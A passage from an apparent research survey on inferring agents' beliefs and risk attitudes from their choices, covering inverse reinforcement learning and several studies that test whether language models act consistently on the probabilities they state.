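produces that policy, where the sum runs over next states s′ and γ is the discount on future rewards. They prove that the reward becomes unique, up to a constant, if the observer sees the agent act on the same reward under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Both results take the transition probabilities as known.

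The formula works for any transition probabilities, so every possible belief fits the policy if the reward is free to vary. With v = 0, the probabilities drop out. For example, the robot that takes the ramp 70% of the time, the lift 20% and the long way 10% could have rewards of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 for the three actions (with λ = 1) and care about nothing that happens afterwards. Its choices would then fit any belief about slipping. This resembles the problem of state-dependent utility.

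An observer who knows the reward can infer more about the agent's beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server earns a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. By also restricting the form of the beliefs, they could estimate how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. A policy's developers know the reward they trained it on, though the policy may not be optimal for that reward.

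### When the demonstrator is risk-averse

Most of this work assumes that the agent maximises expected reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, allow for caution by giving the agent a utility function, which they try to learn from its behaviour. Observing the agent in one environment only partly identifies this function, and observing it in several reduces the ambiguity.

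Singh and colleagues cover a wider class of cautious agents. In their model, a person knows which disturbances can occur but not how likely they are, and minimises the highest expected cost over a set of probabilities. When the observer knows the costs, each action rules out part of the space of possible sets. What remains always contains the person's true set, and in a simulation with three disturbances it closely matched that set after about 20 observed choices. Singh and colleagues also tested a version for sequences of decisions with ten people who had to follow an erratic car in a driving simulator without hitting it. It predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral model.

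Singh and colleagues deliberately absorb the person's probabilities into the set instead of trying to separate belief from caution, so a driver who thinks sudden braking is common may have the same set as one who thinks it is rare but fears it more. Their convergence theorem guarantees only that the recovered set eventually predicts the same actions as the true one, and it requires known costs that are strictly convex in the action. When the costs are also unknown, the method first recovers products of costs and probabilities, which it can separate only approximately.

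In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023), the observer instead designs the environment, including its probabilities. The agents measure risk by a weighted average of expected shortfalls at different levels. The observer starts with a finite list of possible combinations of costs and risk attitude, one of which is correct. Any two combinations would lead to different choices in some environment, so randomly designed environments eventually identify the correct one. In simulations, well-chosen environments identified it much faster than random ones.

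By setting the probabilities of some events, an observer can fix the agent's beliefs about them and recover its caution. The observer could then hold that caution constant and infer the agent's beliefs about events whose probabilities they did not set, as in the procedure with coin flips. This works on a learned policy only if the policy responds to the probabilities the observer sets. A robot trained on a single ramp would keep acting on the slips it had experienced, whatever odds the observer announced.

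## Tests of whether language models act on their stated beliefs

Language models can respond to gambles described in words and state probabilities when asked, so an observer can compare a model's choices with the probabilities it states. Several groups did this in 2026. A mismatch suggests that something other than the stated probability governs the choices. A match is harder to interpret, because a model that guards against bad outcomes can act on its stated beliefs without maximising expected utility.

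### A probability in one conversation, a decision in another

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on medical diagnosis. Two of their settings used patient data on heart disease and diabetes. The other two used simulated children with a fever or persistent crying, generated from a paediatric expert's probability model. In one conversation, each model read a patient's details and stated the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, it read the same details and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The separation stopped the stated probability from influencing the choice.

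The first test checks whether a model's actions carry information about the truth that its stated beliefs leave out. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses half of them as ill. If 40% of the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill, but only 20% of the others, the model's choices must have used information that the stated 30% leaves out. If 30% were its real belief, illness should be equally common in both groups.

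The second test checks whether choices shift consistently with belief. The researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five bands, from lowest to highest. An action's score represents how much better it is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. The model passes if the researchers can find scores for the three actions that make the average score of its chosen actions rise whenever its choices change from one band to the next.

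| Model | Reduction in prediction error from knowing the action | Settings with a clear consistent shift (of four) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 |

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test statistically. Most of the failures were small (see the first column of figures), and the averages for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 at minimal effort are compatible with no reduction. On the second test, nine combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction, and only Llama 4 Scout, in the fever setting, showed a clear reversal.

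Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some near-rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs. "Near-rational" covers agents that maximise expected utility with some randomness in their choices. Yamin and colleagues compare a pass to failing to disprove the report, since a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

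### How a quantile maximiser passes

A quantile maximiser that reports its belief honestly passes the first test. When the possible outcomes are fixed, its choice depends only on its probability that the patient is ill. It therefore treats patients with the same stated probability alike, and its action doesn't help distinguish the ill from the healthy among them. This holds even if it breaks ties at random, because the random choice doesn't depend on the patient's health. The same argument applies to expected-shortfall and worst-case agents, and Yamin and colleagues give a similar result for agents that follow prospect theory, a model of human choice in which losses weigh more than gains.

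A quantile maximiser can also pass the second test. Suppose treating a healthy patient gives a loss of 1, leaving an ill patient untreated gives a loss of 10, and correct decisions give no loss. A quantile maximiser with τ = 0.05 ignores the illness when its probability is below 5%, so it does not treat. At 5% or above, the worst outcome it considers is a loss of 10 without treatment and at most 1 with treatment, so it treats. An expected utility maximiser that regards a missed illness as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment has the same cutoff.

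This works for any two states and two actions, unless one action is at least as good as the other in both states. Apart from ties, the quantile maximiser switches actions once, at a probability of either τ or 1 − τ, and some expected utility maximiser switches at the same point. An expected utility maximiser can still match the quantile maximiser when both can also defer. If deferring is less bad than either error, the quantile maximiser defers whenever the probability is between 5% and 95%, and so does an expected utility maximiser for whom deferring is a twentieth as bad as an error.

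Only a change in the stakes exposes the quantile maximiser, because its cutoff stays at 5% whatever the two errors cost. Suppose the observer tries three pairs of costs:

- With costs of 1 and 2, a 5% cutoff implies that losing 2 is 19 times as bad as losing 1.
- With costs of 2 and 10, it implies that losing 10 is 19 times as bad as losing 2, and therefore 361 times as bad as losing 1.
- With costs of 1 and 10, it implies that losing 10 is only 19 times as bad as losing 1.

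No single utility function fits all three.

### Telling the model what errors cost

In a follow-up, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did vary the penalties for errors. They treated the models' stated probabilities as their beliefs and worked out which penalties best explained their choices. They then told the models the penalty for each kind of error and worked out the implied penalties again.

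The implied costs usually moved towards the stated ones, which would not happen with a pure quantile maximiser. But they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high effort and 25% at minimal effort. An expected-shortfall agent with α = 0.1 would respond to the instruction but overshoot. Told that a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, it would treat whenever the probability of illness was at least 2.5%, as if a missed illness were 39 times as bad. Llama 4 Scout overshot most often, though a model could also overshoot because it applies instructions clumsily.

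When the prompt stated no costs, some models almost always deferred. This implies a cost of deferring near zero, which Yamin and colleagues interpret as an extreme dislike of diagnostic errors. A rule that guards against the worst outcomes would explain the deferrals equally well. When the researchers added a model's own stated probability to the prompt, the models became more decisive. Neither explanation accounts for this, because the addition should change neither a model's belief nor its caution. The share of GPT-5's choices at high effort that fitted its stated beliefs and implied costs rose from 74.6% to 100%. The researchers estimated the costs afresh for that comparison, so the higher figure shows that the new choices were consistent with each other but doesn't show that they followed the old costs.

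The models were also poor at describing their own priorities. When asked in general terms how bad they would consider different outcomes, they gave answers that matched 24% to 58% of their decisions, depending on the model.

### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

A single stated probability may be a noisy report of a steadier belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore collected 16 answers about each case and tested whether one hidden number could account for all of them. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments.

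Three of the answers were about likelihood: a numerical probability, a choice among five probability ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The rest came in three framings, with four versions of each:

- *Instructed cutoff*: screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%.
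- *Error costs*: missing a case costs 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- *Bet*: accepting wins 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

For an agent that minimises expected cost, the three framings of each version are equivalent.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden degree of belief z between 0 and 1. The average stated probability equals z, and the chance of a "yes" to decision j follows

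logit Pr(yes) = a_j + b_j · logit(z), with b_j > 0,

where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)). The chance of a "yes" is one half when logit(z) = −a_j/b_j, and this value of z is the model's implied cutoff for the decision.

They inferred z from the three likelihood answers to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions correctly ordered between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. For the best models, the numerical probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

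These results also suggest that the failures in the clinical study may reflect noise in the stated probabilities. If a stated probability is a noisy measure of z, an action can carry extra information about the truth even when z alone determines both the action and the stated probability. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the first test using their estimate of z, they found that the actions of highly capable models carried little extra information.

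### Cutoffs that do not move

A tail-avoiding model would be easy to spot in this experiment. If it obeyed the instructed cutoffs, it would look normal in the first framing. In the other two, its cutoffs would be far above the instructed ones in one and far below them in the other.

| Ratio | Expected value, both framings | Quantile (τ = 0.05), error costs | Quantile, bet | Expected shortfall (α = 0.1), error costs | Expected shortfall, bet |
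|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 95% | 2.5% | 92% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 95% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 19 | 5% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% | 90.5% |

Both agents screen readily because screening protects against the larger loss. They nearly always decline bets because accepting one exposes them to a loss they could avoid. A worst-case agent would screen anyone who might be ill and refuse every bet it was not certain to win. In the bottom row, under error costs, the quantile maximiser has the same cutoff as an agent that minimises expected cost, so an experimenter who tried only that ratio could not tell the two apart.

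Smolin and Wilder compared the implied cutoffs of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra, the strongest of the three, came closest to the instructed values, and its cutoffs changed little with the framing. The weaker models strayed further and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. A higher cutoff for bets fits a tail rule, but as Smolin and Wilder note, it also fits ordinary risk aversion. How the cutoff changes with the size of the prize is better evidence than its level, since a risk-averse expected utility maximiser would accept a lower chance of winning for a larger prize and a quantile maximiser would not.

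Predictions across framings support the same conclusion. The researchers fitted their model to decisions in two framings and used it to predict decisions in the third. For the most capable language models, these predictions still explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. They would have failed for a language model that declined nearly every bet but screened nearly every patient.

The experiment doesn't show how these models would bet if they risked a catastrophic loss, because no bet could lose them more than one point. An agent that maximises expected value subject to a cap on its probability of ruin would have bet like an ordinary expected-value maximiser, since none of the bets could ruin it.

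### Nine stakes and a known answer

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used data from which the correct probability could be calculated. The model read a table of past cases and stated the probability of a positive outcome for a new case. Separately, it chose a label for that case under nine pairs of penalties for false positives and false negatives. Each pair sets a cutoff, the probability above which the positive label is the better choice, and the cutoffs run from 10% to 90%. If a model gives the positive label at every cutoff up to 60% and the negative label from 70%, its decisions imply a belief between 60% and 70%.

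GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort switched exactly once in every case. Without reasoning, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on task difficulty. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning switched exactly once in only 45% to 71% of cases, so in many cases its decisions revealed no single belief.

A quantile maximiser with τ = 0.05 would also switch once, but in the wrong place. For any probability between 5% and 95%, it avoids the worse of the two possible errors, so it switches where they are equally bad and appears to believe 50%. Its stated probability could also be 50%, because Sun and colleagues told the models that their reports would be scored by the quadratic rule, under which a quantile maximiser with a belief in that range does best to report 50%. The experimenter would notice that both its report and its choices misrepresent its belief only because the table of past cases gives the right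 probability.

On the simplest tasks, GPT-5.5 at medium effort made the best decision at all nine cutoffs, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models at high effort. However, the prompt told them to choose the label with the lower expected cost. The results show that the models can minimise expected cost when told to, but they may use a different rule when the prompt doesn't specify one.

### Checking purchases against a theorem

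All these methods start from a stated probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing choices alone, using theorems that give the exact conditions under which some belief and utility function could have produced them. Savage's theorem needs the agent's preferences over every conceivable act, which no experiment can collect. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a version in 2015 that works for a finite list of purchases.

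The model gets a budget to spend on securities, each of which pays one unit in a single state and nothing otherwise. For example, the two states might be rain and dry weather. In one purchase, a rain security costs 2 and a dry one costs 1, and the model buys 40 rain and 20 dry. In another, both cost 1, and it buys 30 rain and 70 dry. The model bought more rain securities and fewer dry ones when rain securities were relatively more expensive, which no risk-averse expected utility maximiser with fixed beliefs would do.

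The general condition extends this comparison to longer chains. Write x_t(s) for the amount bought for state s in purchase t, and p_t(s) for its price. List any pairs of amounts in which the first is larger than the second, such that each state appears as often among the first amounts as among the second, and so does each purchase. Then divide the price of the first amount in each pair by the price of the second. The condition is that the product of these ratios is at most 1:

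∏ᵢ p_{tᵢ}(sᵢ) / p_{t′ᵢ}(s′ᵢ) ≤ 1.

In the example, the pairs are 40 and 30 rain securities and 70 and 20 dry ones. The ratios are 2/1 and 1/1, and their product is 2, so the model fails the test.

When an expected utility maximiser buys some of a security, the security's price is proportional to μ(s)·u′(x), where μ(s) is the probability the agent assigns to the state and u′(x) is the value of one more unit when it already has x. The condition works because balancing the states cancels the unknown probabilities, and balancing the purchases cancels the differences in budget. This leaves a product of ratios of u′, each at most 1 because a risk-averse agent values an extra unit no more when it already has more.

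Echenique and Saito also proved the converse: if the purchases satisfy the condition, there is a probability distribution that gives every state a positive chance and a concave utility function that together make all the purchases optimal. Andrews stresses that no further test of the same data could then reject expected utility. He also proposes scoring near misses by how far one must relax the condition before the data satisfy it.

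An agent can pass the test even when many beliefs fit its purchases. A worst-case agent, for example, always buys equal amounts for every state, so it cannot fail. Failing would require a list of pairs in which every first amount exceeds its partner, but balancing the purchases makes the total of the first amounts equal the total of their partners. Any probability that gives each state a positive chance fits the agent's purchases, if the utility function has a kink at each amount it bought.

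With two states, a quantile maximiser also passes. It buys equal amounts if both states have probabilities above τ, and otherwise spends everything on the more likely state. With three states, it can fail. The quantile maximiser in the earlier three-state example values an act at its payoff in a calm year or the better of its payoffs in a recession and a crash, whichever is lower. It therefore buys equal amounts for a calm year and for whichever of the other two states is cheaper.

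| Purchase | Prices: calm, recession, crash | Budget | Amounts bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 80 | 20, 20, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 20 | 10, 0, 10 |

The first purchase contains 20 calm-year securities and no crash securities, while the second contains 10 of each. Comparing the purchases for each type of security gives the product 3/1 × 1/2 = 1.5, so expected utility cannot explain them.

Andrews found no published test of this kind on a language model. Researchers have extended the condition to state-dependent utility. They have also developed similar tests for agents with several priors, which Dembo and colleagues used on people. To test models that guard against the worst outcomes, an experimenter would want at least three states and widely varying prices.

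### Probabilities that do not add up

An agent can have imprecise or inconsistent beliefs and still act on them. Several studies find that recent models state probabilities that break the rules of probability, and that the size of the violations depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested models on 480 pairs of opposite statements, such as "the label is X" and "the label is not X". The probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. For Jev, a model built to output probabilities, the sums were off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, they were off by 0.293 when the researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", and by 0.122 when they asked it to write out its probabilities.

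Qwen's first set of figures usually summed to less than 1, and in 196 of the 480 pairs the model leaned towards "no" for both statements. Matching probabilities that sum to less than 1 are a sign that an agent is averse to unknown odds. But Qwen was answering questions, not choosing between bets, and its written probabilities summed to slightly more than 1 on average. If Qwen had a stable set of priors, both methods would give sums on the same side of 1.

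Models follow some rules of probability more reliably than others. On the English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, while Mistral Large did so in 10% of cases. Sonnet and Gemini made this mistake in 5% of cases in some other languages. But all five models tested in English broke another rule, about how probabilities should change with a dose, in 28% to 33% of cases. Coherence is also separate from acting on one's beliefs. Yamin and colleagues checked whether a model's probability of illness equalled the average of its probabilities given each possible value of a further patient detail. Models that did well on their two tests of acting on beliefs did not necessarily do well on this coherence test.

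### Measured attitudes to risk

Direct measurements of risk attitude have given mixed results. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested four axioms of expected utility and found that models complied more when they reasoned before answering. In a closer study of the small model Qwen3-4B, they found that with reasoning on, it chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected value. A low-quantile maximiser would have refused every gamble with a substantial chance of winning nothing.

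The same model nearly always preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one. Because the researchers had matched the two options in expected value, this preference could come from a strong aversion to unknown odds or from just a weak habit of breaking ties in favour of the known chance.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated how heavily models weigh a loss relative to an equal gain. The ratio ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across models, compared with about 2 for people. Prospect theory best described the choices of eight of the nine models, though those choices mostly tracked expected value.

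By contrast, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that all twelve of their models were risk-averse. The models chose between investments described by average return and standard deviation, answering immediately with a single letter. Reordering the options or adding an irrelevant third one changed how strongly the models preferred one investment to another.

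Such choices cannot distinguish steep utility from a tail rule. One example in the study is a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. If returns follow a bell curve, the 5% quantiles are about −11% and −21%, so a quantile maximiser would choose the first, as would an investor with a strong enough dislike of variance. Gambles with a rare, severe loss that varies in size would distinguish the two, but none of these three studies reports estimates from such gambles.

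### Is it belief, and whose?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe a view called *interpretationism*, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. By this standard, the high accuracy of predictions about the most capable models is direct evidence that they have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder do not commit to interpretationism. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything, and claim only that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting behaviour.

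Others object that models contradict themselves when a question is reworded, and that their stated confidence does not match their bets. Smolin and Wilder reply that people do the same, and we do not conclude from this that they have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's own results support a middle position. Weaker models' answers still varied with one hidden quantity, but the models did not consistently convert it into numbers and decisions.

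Agents that guard against the worst outcomes raise a different difficulty for interpretationism. Their choices are easy to predict, but almost any probabilities we attribute to them predict those choices equally well. An interpretationist would have to say that such an agent has no definite degrees of belief, which is close to the constructivist position on human preferences. A realist could say that the agent has them but its choices don't reveal them. For a language model, the realist can at least look for evidence in its stated probabilities or its internal workings.

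There is also disagreement about whether the believer would be the trained model, a persona the model adopts, or a single *instance*, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. To compare model and instance, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. One instance's answers still helped predict another's decisions, though usually less well than the other's own answers did. The trained model seems to supply a shared starting point from which each conversation can move away.

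*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also suggests attributing beliefs to a model within a single conversation. The probabilities models gave in separate conversations frequently broke the rules of probability, but stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. For practical purposes, Andrews leans towards attributing beliefs to the persona. He recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether probabilities should agree across roles.

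A persona can also change the decision rule. Qwen3-4B chose by expected value until Tak and colleagues prompted it to act afraid. Although the prompt didn't change the odds, the model then stopped gambling almost entirely and rejected every bet that mixed gains with losses. Its choices revealed hardly anything, and the researchers could no longer estimate its loss aversion.

An observer's choice of whose beliefs to infer affects how they should ask questions. Finding one belief with coin flips takes about twenty gambles. If each gamble is offered in a new conversation, the answers may come from instances with different beliefs, but if all are offered in one conversation, each answer can influence the next. Sun and colleagues compared decisions made in separate and shared conversations after training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to state accurate probabilities of hail. Training cut the expected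 loss from the model's errors in belief by 12.5% of the maximum possible loss. The total loss from its decisions about whether to issue a warning fell by 2.4% of that maximum when it decided in a separate conversation, and by 11.1% when it decided in the same conversation, with its stated probability still in view.
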